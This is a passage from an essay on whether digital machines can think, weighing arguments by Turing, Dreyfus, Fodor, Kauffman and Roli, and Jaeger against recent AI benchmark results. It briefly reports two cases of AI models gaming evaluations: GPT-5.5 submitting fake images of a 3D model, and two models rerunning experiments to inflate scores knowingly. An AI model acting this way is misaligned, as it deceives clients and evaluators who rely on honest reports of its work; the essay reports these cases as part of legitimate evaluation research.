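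A proof that people obey no complete laws of behaviour would also show that they aren't machines. But, as Turing had told Polanyi, such laws may exist even though nobody has found them yet. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

Trained networks are certainly machines, yet nobody can state the rules by which a language model, for example, avoids a rude reply. So the lack of a rulebook doesn't separate people from digital machines. However, Turing's reply shows only that people might be machines. It doesn't help engineers who hope to build a mind by writing the rules down, as most AI researchers tried to do for the next three decades.

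### Dreyfus on skill

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that approach in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought it depended on four assumptions:

- **Biological:** the brain works by something like on–off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind applies formal rules to pieces of information.
- **Epistemological:** people can put all knowledge, including skill, into formal rules.
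- **Ontological:** the world consists of facts that are independent of one another.

Someone could give up the psychological assumption and keep the epistemological one. A cyclist doesn't solve equations to stay upright, but physicists can write equations that describe how she does it. Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics but denied that this gives any reason to expect rules for common sense, because physics describes the motion of matter, not what a situation means to someone.

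In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a revised edition of his earlier book, Dreyfus (1992) credits his brother Stuart with the argument about skill that he had been missing. Beginners at chess follow rules about features that anyone can spot, such as how many pieces each side has. With experience they notice things that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and later they set goals and view the board in terms of those goals. A master sees within seconds that White must attack, and for a grandmaster the right move simply comes to mind. Dreyfus sees no reason to think that grandmasters still use the beginner's rules unconsciously. He compares that idea to supposing that people who learned to cycle with training wheels now ride on invisible ones.

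The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan had to add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

Critics replied that this describes how expertise feels, not what produces it. The brain might apply rules too fast for anyone to notice. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, argued that nobody had proposed a specific alternative. The brothers had suggested that the brain stores something like holograms of past situations, but Dreyfus later admitted this wasn't convincing. Neural networks, which learn from examples, gave him a much better answer in the 1980s.

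Those networks ran on ordinary digital computers, though, so the answer limits Dreyfus's argument to symbolic programs. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights to choose chess moves without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It learned from examples produced by a conventional program that does look ahead, but human intuition about chess also comes partly from years of slow analysis. If expertise is an immediate response learned from many cases, a digital machine can have it. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that nobody had proved even rule-based AI impossible.

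### Gifts, dogs and windows

Dreyfus's other main argument was that context doesn't divide into independent facts. He took an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described a society where people exchange gifts. Anyone who receives a gift must wait and then give something different in return, because handing back an identical object at once amounts to a refusal. A program could store this as a rule, but it would then need more rules about how long to wait and what counts as different. People who grew up in the culture respond without consulting such rules. Dreyfus concluded that knowing what a gift is isn't separate from knowing how to give one.

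The biggest attempt to prove Dreyfus wrong was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat's team set out to write down everything that readers of an encyclopedia take for granted, including that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Lenat illustrated the difficulty with two sentences: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know that "it" is the dog. If the second sentence were "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it," they would know that "it" was the window. Dreyfus thought that people settle such cases by imagining how they would feel and what they could do, and that a machine would therefore need something like a human body.

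Dreyfus's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1965 he wrote that no program could yet play chess at amateur level, not, as people often say, that no computer would ever play decent chess. A program beat him two years later. His mistakes are in his 1972 book, which said that programs could handle chess and Go only partly, and that digital computers could not translate or recognize distorted patterns at all. Computers have since beaten the best players at both games, and they now routinely translate and recognize distorted patterns. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 examined about 200 million positions a second. No grandmaster plays that way, so the result refuted his view of what programs could achieve but not his account of how people play.

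Dreyfus also seems to have been wrong that a machine needs a body to have common sense, at least as far as performance goes. Defenders of Cyc cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth, couldn't use her hands to read braille, and had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, a body that moved through the world and long practice in talking to people, and that she might need all of these to learn from books. Language models lack her body and upbringing, yet they handle sentences about dogs and windows easily. They learn from text written by people with bodies, so their abilities may still depend on human bodies, but the machine itself apparently doesn't need one.

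Dreyfus was right about the symbolic programs. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation, and he thought common sense might consist of about ten million facts. Lenat gave Cyc a 60% chance of success. Cyc eventually held more than twice as many facts as Minsky had estimated. Lenat had also hoped it would learn to educate itself from books, but it never did.

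### The robot and the wagon

AI researchers had meanwhile run into the problem of context in a more precise form. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were using logic to work out the results of actions. In one example, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then dials it. To prove that this works, they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because logic alone doesn't imply that anything stays the same. With *n* actions and *m* facts, a program might need *n* × *m* such statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 facts could require 100,000, nearly all about changes that don't happen. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

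A story that Dennett told in 1984 makes a good worked case. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, and the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot plans to pull the wagon out. (The blue walls are an added detail.)

| Fact before the action | Still true afterwards? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wagon is in the room | no | the robot pulled it out |
| The battery is in the room | no | it was on the wagon |
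| The bomb is in the room | no | it was on the wagon |
| The battery is on the wagon | yes | pulling the wagon doesn't unload it |
| The walls are blue | yes | pulling a wagon doesn't affect paint |

With a default rule, the designers don't need to write out the last two rows. Under this rule, a fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true before and the action didn't make it false. The designers then have to list only what each action changes, which in this example is that pulling a wagon moves the wagon and whatever is on it.

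Early defaults sometimes led to wrong conclusions. In an example from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. A program that assumed as few changes as possible could conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived, since this involves no more changes than the gun staying loaded and Fred dying. Logicians have since found defaults that avoid this error, and they generally regard the original problem as solved.

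The default works because the designers have already chosen which facts to list and which effects matter. Dennett's story is about robots that have to make those choices themselves. The first robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon but doesn't work out that pulling the wagon will move the bomb too, so the bomb blows it up. The second tries to work out every consequence of its plan, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it is still identifying and ignoring thousands of them when the bomb goes off.

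Jerry Fodor made the difficulty look worse. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so the assumption that most facts stay the same holds only for a sensible choice of facts. Fodor also argued that any of a person's beliefs may be relevant to any other, and that how reasonable a belief is depends on how well it fits with all the rest. As he understood computation, each step responds only to the form of the symbols it operates on, so a computation can't take account of a whole system of beliefs without checking them all. He had defended computational theories of perception and language for years, so it was a large concession to doubt that they extended to general reasoning.

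But people don't take account of everything they believe either. They walk to a shop on a Wednesday afternoon, forgetting that it closes early that day. To match them, a machine would need a quick, fallible way of finding most of what matters, and Fodor did not prove that such a method is impossible. Dreyfus's version of the point is harder to dismiss. A symbolic program takes longer to find relevant facts as it stores more facts, whereas people who know a lot about a subject find relevant things more easily.

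### What training does to the problem

What a trained network has learned is spread across its weights. It has no list of facts to update or search, so it needs no statement that pulling a wagon leaves the walls unchanged. For a given network and text, computing the next token takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the training data was one book or a million, so the slowdown that Dreyfus described doesn't occur.

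Networks of the transformer design also have a mechanism called attention for picking out what matters in a text. When such a network processes the word "it", it computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose, leaving out the other words, that "dog" scores 2 and "window" scores 0 after "She wanted it". The share for "dog" is

e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) ≈ 7.39 ÷ 8.39 ≈ 0.88,

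so information from "dog" counts for far more than information from "window". After "She smashed it", a well-trained network might give the opposite scores. Real networks do this many times over in every layer, and any word can change the effect of any later one. Each step is still simple arithmetic, but the result depends on the whole text, which is close to what Fodor thought computation couldn't manage.

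The scores depend on training, so a network treats as relevant whatever reduced its errors on the examples, and this may fail on new cases. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65%. These were weak models by the standards of late 2026, but the mistake suggests they had learned to use every number, since almost every number in a school problem matters. Dreyfus and his brother had used a similar example in 1992, a probably apocryphal story about a network that seemed to detect tanks among trees but had learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

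So training moves much of the wider problem to an earlier stage. People's sense of relevance also comes from earlier stages, evolution and upbringing, so this doesn't make networks different in kind from people. The Dreyfus brothers argued in 1988 that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, feelings and bodily abilities. If they were right, networks should keep making mistakes where the relevant considerations are hard to state.

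### Paid projects

A long piece of work tests this better than a single sentence does, because whoever does the work must repeatedly decide what matters. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test using real freelance projects. The Chinese outlet 新智元 describes the design in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The test has 240 projects from 358 freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent (a model that can use a computer and other tools) gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

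The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of the rise to 16.1% came from the set-up around the model. In July a second agent played a demanding client, checked the files against the brief and sent the work back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for its rivals.

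Even so, agents now complete roughly 90 more of these projects than they could thirteen months earlier, though they have not acquired human needs or bodies. On those projects, the obstacle was one of degree. Agents still fail at most of the projects. The index also leaves out a good deal of ordinary work, since a client who writes a brief and selects the files has already done much to separate what is relevant from what isn't.

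AI judges can't yet replace human judges. 新智元 reports that the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its success rate is 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

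The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples of task length also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

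METR's horizon tasks have checkable answers and come with most of the information needed to do them, whereas work inside a company often depends on things nobody has written down. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google gave for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Staff at the research group Epoch AI tried models on their own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best model averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

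METR has also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that they designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

Dreyfus would have expected roughly this pattern, but it has a simpler explanation. Developers improve models largely by rewarding correct answers, and a computer can check code far more easily than it can check whether a research question is worth asking. Scarce feedback would slow progress on judgement without ruling it out. Over a year, METR's ratings of the newest models' test designs have risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

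### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models can do original research from start to finish by asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training language models (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The standard was a method people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method. Each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

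Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the results, so it was a failure of honesty more than a failure to recognize what was relevant.

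The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People chose to publish the human method because it worked, and most research projects produce nothing as good. Epoch used only one such method. A fairer test would give several human researchers the same problem and the same computing time.

Newer models that already knew of the method still didn't match its performance, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. Fable 5.1 started to build the published method, but misjudged what several bad results meant and gave it up. Dreyfus thought that people learn that sort of judgement only from long experience.

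## New uses for things: can an algorithm leave its own categories?

Deciding what matters in a situation often means noticing what the things at hand could be used for. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a wax-soaked rag, stuff it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape, although corks aren't made for that purpose. In the 1960s the American psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A level surface, for example, offers a place to sit. Kauffman and Roli, who use the cork as an example, define an affordance as "the possible use, by me, of X to accomplish Y". An affordance depends on the agent as well as the thing, so a kitchen chair affords sitting to an adult but not to a horse.

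Kauffman and Roli argue that people and other organisms find new affordances all the time and that no computer can. Their argument is supposed to apply to anything a Turing machine can do, so it covers trained networks as well as the hand-written rules that Dreyfus's best arguments were against.

### Screwdrivers and engine blocks

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. No one can list all the uses of a thing, and the uses have no natural order.
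2. No one can deduce one use of a thing from another.
3. An algorithm only deduces conclusions from categories and rules it already has.
4. So an algorithm can't find a use that lies outside those categories.
5. General intelligence requires finding such uses.

Therefore no computer can have general intelligence.

Kauffman and Roli use a screwdriver to illustrate the problem of listing an object's uses. It can drive a screw, open a can of paint, scratch a back or wedge a door closed. Tied to a stick, it can spear fish, and its owner can rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. They ask whether the number of uses is exactly 16 or infinite, and answer that it is indefinite. They also argue that an object's uses don't follow from one another. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts, but someone who knows only that it makes a good paperweight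 can't deduce that it will open a coconut.

Kauffman and Roli argue that induction and abduction can't find new uses either. Induction takes someone from many black ravens to the conclusion that all ravens are black, but only if they can already recognise ravens. Abduction looks for a likely explanation, as when a corridor light doesn't come on and someone supposes that the bulb is broken, but a program can only choose among explanations it already has. People must therefore "just see" new uses, according to Kauffman and Roli, who think this requires a partly quantum mind.

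They are probably right that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver. They infer that set theory doesn't apply to uses, and therefore that numbers, equations and logic can't either. But nobody can say exactly how many hills there are in Scotland, because it is vague where one hill ends and the next begins, and geographers still describe hills mathematically. Finding one use also doesn't require a list of all of them. People and language models produce new English sentences even though no one has listed every sentence. The lack of a natural order doesn't matter much, since any particular purpose supplies one. For cracking coconuts, an engine block is better than a shoe, and a shoe is better than a sponge.

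Being a good paperweight doesn't imply being a good coconut cracker, but people don't usually infer one use from another. They notice that the block is heavy and has hard corners, and they know that coconut shells break. Kauffman and Roli accept that a program could find the use in this way if it knew that the block has rigid, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. So the argument depends on whether a program can get such knowledge, and the categories it involves, without a programmer writing them in.

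### What a computation deduces

Kauffman and Roli, citing the philosopher Saul Kripke, say that a Turing machine operates "algorithmically, hence deductively". This is right in the sense that a program's output follows logically from the program and its input. But we can deduce only that the program will print that output, not that the output is true.

A rule from the French mathematician Laplace shows the difference. If someone has seen *n* ravens, all of them black, the rule gives the chance that the next one is black as

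(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

After ten black ravens, this probability is 11/12, or about 0.92. The arithmetic is certain, but the eleventh raven may still be white. A program that uses the rule to predict a black raven therefore makes an induction, even though each of its steps can be deduced. Similarly, a language model can suggest cracking a coconut on an engine block even though nothing in its input or weights logically implies that this will work.

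The stronger part of the argument is about categories. Kauffman and Roli compare a computer program to a world of LEGO bricks, which can form an enormous number of structures but join only in the ways their maker intended. Someone who also has sticky tape and a cutter can join and divide the pieces anywhere, and is "no longer trapped inside the realm of algorithms".

This is a good description of a symbolic program. A trained network also has a fixed set of instructions, but these don't fix what it can learn to recognise. Suppose a network receives a photograph as a list of brightness values, in which nothing is labelled as an edge. If training gives one artificial neuron a weight of −1 for one pixel and 1 for the pixel next to it, the neuron's output is 0 where the two are equally bright. Where brightness jumps from 20 to 200, the output is

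(−1 × 20) + (1 × 200) = 180.

The neuron now detects edges, although nobody gave the network that category. Later layers can combine edges into corners, and corners into boxes. Othello-GPT developed the categories "mine" and "yours" in much the same way, from lists of moves that contained neither.

A defender can reply that training only selects among settings of the weights that were possible from the start, but people also work with fixed sets of possibilities and still find new uses for things. At 16 bits per weight, the LLaMa model from the Turing-test trials has 2 to the power of about 6.5 trillion possible settings, and training can't take it outside them. A novelist is similarly limited to the possible strings of letters. Brains probably have a similar limit, because noise restricts how many different states a nerve signal can have. Even the tape and the cutter consist of atoms, which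 come in about ninety natural kinds and join only in certain ways.

Kauffman and Roli also cite Abigail Devereaux's result that no one inside the universe can have a complete model of it. That limit applies to people as much as to computers.

Kauffman had made a similar argument about metaphor in 2015, using Macbeth's "tomorrow and tomorrow and tomorrow" speech. He argues that metaphors are neither true nor false and that no set of propositions fixed in advance can exhaust their meanings, so the mind is creative in ways that nobody can state beforehand. He adds that if mathematics needs propositions, it can't prove that no such set can exhaust a metaphor's meanings.

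He may well be right that no paraphrase captures everything in the speech, but no reader does either. A good reader finds a few apt meanings and perhaps one that nobody had noticed. A language model can offer such readings too, without storing the speech as a set of propositions. It represents "petty" as a long list of numbers, which can place the word near "small" in some respects and near "spiteful" in others, and the surrounding words change those numbers. Searle would deny that the model understands Macbeth's despair, but that objection doesn't depend on how many meanings the speech has.

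### Is a robot's search blind?

Kauffman and Roli treat robots separately because a robot can learn things by trial and error that its program doesn't contain. Besides symbol grounding and the frame problem, they raise a difficulty of their own. To crack a coconut with an engine block, a robot might have to turn the block 40 degrees, tip it to an angle of 24 degrees, pick up the coconut and drive it against a corner, hard enough to crack it but not to destroy it. After turning the block, the robot can't tell that it is any closer to success, so it can't build on partial successes and has to search blindly.

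Feedback after each step greatly shortens the search. Suppose a task has six steps with ten options each. If the robot finds out whether it chose well only at the end of a complete attempt, it may have to try all 10⁶ combinations, which would take almost two years at one a minute. If it finds out after each step, it needs at most 60 tries, which would take an hour.

But robots can often measure partial progress. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023) describes methods in which a robot learns a model of its surroundings from its own experience and uses it to choose what to try next. The robot scores a plan partly by how well the expected results match its goal, and partly by how much it expects to learn. Asking for the address of the best apple shop scores well for learning, although it doesn't produce an apple.

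Suppose a robot believes that exactly one of eight objects will crack a coconut, and considers each equally likely. Its uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It tries a wooden mallet, which fails in a way that shows wood is too soft. If four of the eight objects are wooden, four possibilities remain, and the uncertainty falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The robot has made measurable progress even though the coconut is still whole. To rule out all the wooden objects at once, it must be able to group objects by material, but networks can learn such groupings, as the edge detector shows. Without them, the robot would have to search blindly, as would a person who had never seen anything break.

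Kauffman and Roli also undermine their own objection by giving evolution as their main example of creativity, since evolution shows that blind search can find new uses, given enough time. Lungfish had lungs for breathing air. When water got into the lungs, the ratio of air to water let the fish sense whether it would float or sink, and the lungs evolved into a swim bladder. No one foresaw this use, and evolution found it by what they call "stumbling upon" affordances.

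An algorithm has done something similar with real hardware. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an experiment in which a program designed electronic circuits by random variation and selection, favouring those whose output oscillated. One successful circuit was a radio rather than an oscillator. It picked up signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial. People had chosen the goal, but the program had no category for radios or aerials.

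Kauffman and Roli conclude only that a robot will "rarely" find a new series of uses in the time available. That is a difference of degree, since a faster robot, or one with a better model of its surroundings, would find one more often.

### Tests with ropes, hammers and surfboards

Kauffman and Roli predicted that if passing the Turing test requires finding new affordances, machines without bodies will never pass it. Language models have since passed it, though the interrogators rarely asked about new uses for objects such as engine blocks.

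Psychologists have a more direct test that asks people for unusual uses of common objects. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave it to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average, but the best human answers matched or beat them. This is weak evidence that chatbots can find new uses, because people have written a lot about uses for objects like rope, and a chatbot may be repeating what they wrote. The test also doesn't check whether the ideas would work.

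In the same year, Yufei Tian and colleagues used more than 1,600 practical problems that people could solve only by using things in unusual ways, which came closer to Kauffman and Roli's examples. People did well on everyday problems but struggled when they lacked specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions. They made fewer such mistakes when the researchers had them check their plans step by step. The 2023 models were far weaker than current ones, so their mistakes are weak evidence of any permanent limit.

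Robots have also improvised with tools. Mengdi Xu and colleagues (2023) used a language model to plan robots' actions. A four-legged robot laid a surfboard across the gap between two sofas and walked over it, and a robot arm used a hammer to pull a milk carton within reach. Nobody had told the system to use the surfboard as a bridge, but the researchers had described the objects and their positions in words and numbers and supplied a set of basic movements.

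*Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) criticises this way of testing. Understanding an object involves separating it from its background, predicting how it will behave and recognising what can be done with it, and animals do all three together. Most AI benchmarks test one of these abilities and supply the results of the others, so the testers do much of the hard work. When a prompt lists the objects in a scene, for example, the AI doesn't have to pick them out itself.

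Robots that work from cameras avoid some of this help. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, where they had to handle unfamiliar dishes and clothes. However, the robots used these objects in ordinary ways. The experiment shows that a trained network can recognise a familiar affordance in an unfamiliar object, which is easier than finding a new affordance.

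### Games without instructions

A test that doesn't tell the player what anything is for would be fairer to Kauffman and Roli. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of machine intelligence, built such a test from 135 small computer games and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and pictures of familiar things such as keys and flowers.

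The designers also tried to make blind search useless. They had a program play each game at random for up to a million steps to check for levels after the first that could be won by luck. They generally rejected a level if random play would beat it more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level, so the statement that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that everyone can. A machine's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a fairly good human player:

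score for a level = (human actions ÷ machine's actions)².

A machine scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the person, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing. The test stops a machine that takes more than five times as many actions as a typical person.

In December 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reported on a method that kept a map of every screen it had reached and tried new actions systematically, starting with those that looked most promising. It did much better than the language models of the time on early versions of the games. When the full test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored under 1%. This was the kind of failure Kauffman and Roli would have expected, but it lasted only about six months:

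| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% comes from ARC Prize, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that the 100% needed the special set-up. Because of the squaring, a model could score 70.3% by completing every level with about 19% more actions than the human standard. ARC Prize also lists scores of 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, so models from other companies than OpenAI can do this too.

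The adaptation concerns memory. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapted set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. OpenAI had argued for this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

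The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that only a common set-up allows fair comparisons between companies. That is a good reason to publish both scores. For a comparison with people, though, the adapted set-up seems fairer, since human players don't forget their thoughts after every move. Memory had a very large effect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adaptation even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its best result without the adaptation. Engineers can add memory to a digital machine without changing what kind of machine it is.

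A more serious objection would be that people helped the model. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one version of a game when researchers gave it a hand-made strategy, but it stayed at 0% on another game with the same help. The later adaptation records the model's own work and adds no advice about how to play.

GPT-6 Astra's play also bears on Kauffman and Roli's claim that a program can't add symbols for new possibilities. ARC Prize found that it recorded the rules of unfamiliar games in a shorthand it had invented. In one game, its notes included "hub q2" for the position of a rotating part. It built this shorthand from existing letters and numbers, but people also coin words from existing sounds. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. Marcus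 expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

A smaller system shows more clearly how such a search works. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run on a single graphics card without internet access. Each agent forms a hypothesis about a game's rules, tests it with a few actions, and records in a file which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. The system's weights didn't change in response to the test games, yet it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Ruling out a hypothesis is partial progress, so this search isn't blind. However, Frieder built the system for this competition, so part of the credit for its strategy belongs to its designer.

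The games may also be less new to the models than they look. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained models on many puzzles similar to its two earlier tests, perhaps without meaning to. Gemini 3, for example, used the right colour codes for these puzzles without being told them. Developers could also have trained later models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, although the private games differ from the public ones by design. But people also bring experience of other games, and finding new uses for old knowledge is what Kauffman and Roli said machines couldn't do.

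### Large worlds and goals of one's own

A computer game is still much tidier than a garage, with a handful of controls, exact rules and a guaranteed solution. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, call such a setting a "small world", a term from the statistician Leonard Savage. Every problem in a small world is well defined. Organisms live in a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and nobody has defined the problem. What counts as a problem also depends on the organism. A paramecium, a single cell, has to drill through water as if it were syrup. A porpoise is hardly affected by this stickiness but has to cope with the way water flows around its body.

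Jaeger and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Before anyone can apply rules to a situation, someone has to decide which features are relevant and so turn it into a well-defined problem.
2. An algorithm would have to search for the right features. But someone would first have to define that search, and then the search for that definition, and so on without end.
3. Organisms avoid this regress because they have goals of their own, which make some features matter to them.
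4. Only something that constantly makes and repairs itself, and can die, has goals of its own.

They conclude that agency and thought are not, at heart, computation.

A trained network doesn't search for a definition of the problem before it responds, because training has already made it favour some features over others. It therefore avoids the regress that would follow if every decision about relevance needed an earlier search. Jaeger and colleagues object that an external programmer has to supply an algorithm's frame, even if only implicitly, and that algorithms can't solve problems that no one has "precoded". But nobody coded the rules of ARC-AGI-3's private games into GPT-6 Astra. If anything a network can learn to do counts as implicitly "precoded", then evolution has precoded people in the same sense.

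Jaeger and colleagues also accept that an algorithm can mimic how organisms find what is relevant. They compare their argument to Gödel's theorem and claim only that no algorithm captures the process completely. So even if they are right, a machine might perform as well as people, though they may have shown that it would do so by a different process.

The point about goals holds up better against these replies than the rest. Jaeger and colleagues say that a system for which nothing is good or bad can't tell what is relevant to it. A bacterium's enzymes drive the chemical reactions that replace them, and if the reactions stop, the bacterium dies. Sugar fuels those reactions, so it is good for the bacterium regardless of what anyone thinks. A hurricane also keeps itself going for a while by drawing energy from its surroundings, but it doesn't make its own parts. A language model doesn't either.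 People build and power its computers, and while it is in use, its weights stay the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

This is a real difference between living things and current AI systems, but it matters less for solving problems than Jaeger and colleagues suggest. A locksmith can see which parts of a stranger's lock matter without caring what is behind the door. People also judge what is relevant in chess or number theory, even when it has no connection with staying alive. An agent needs a goal to judge relevance, but someone else can supply that goal. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the instructions for the models include the sentence "Your goal is to win", and the models have to discover what winning involves.

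Having one's own goals matters more for deciding what is worth doing. The person who rents out the fish spear found a new use for a screwdriver partly by wanting something new from it, a share of the catch. A language model can suggest such schemes because it has learned what people tend to want, but as far as anyone knows, it gains nothing if someone adopts one. Kauffman and Roli's definition of an affordance refers to a use "by me", and it is unclear whether a current model has any goals of its own that a thing could serve.

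Even this doesn't separate digital machines from everything else. Analogue and quantum computers don't make or repair themselves either, and on this view Kauffman's trans-Turing system would have no goals of its own unless it was also alive. A robot that had to find its own energy and replace its own parts, however, could have a digital controller. Jaeger and colleagues would probably answer that the robot would have to manufacture itself as thoroughly as a cell does, not just repair itself. Engineers are far from being able to build such a robot. A simulated cell in a computer wouldn't be at risk of starving, so if Jaeger and colleagues are right, the robot's goals would have to come from its body as well as its program.

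## Is human-like thought too hard to learn from data?

Kauffman and Roli hold that no computation could do everything a mind does. By contrast, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-workers accept computationalism, and therefore that some program behaves as people do. But they deny that anyone could find such a program in a realistic time by training a machine on human behaviour.

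Strictly, this would not be a difference in kind, because unlimited time would remove it. Van Rooij and colleagues don't find that reassuring, and quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. Their argument includes a theorem, which makes it easier to check than most.

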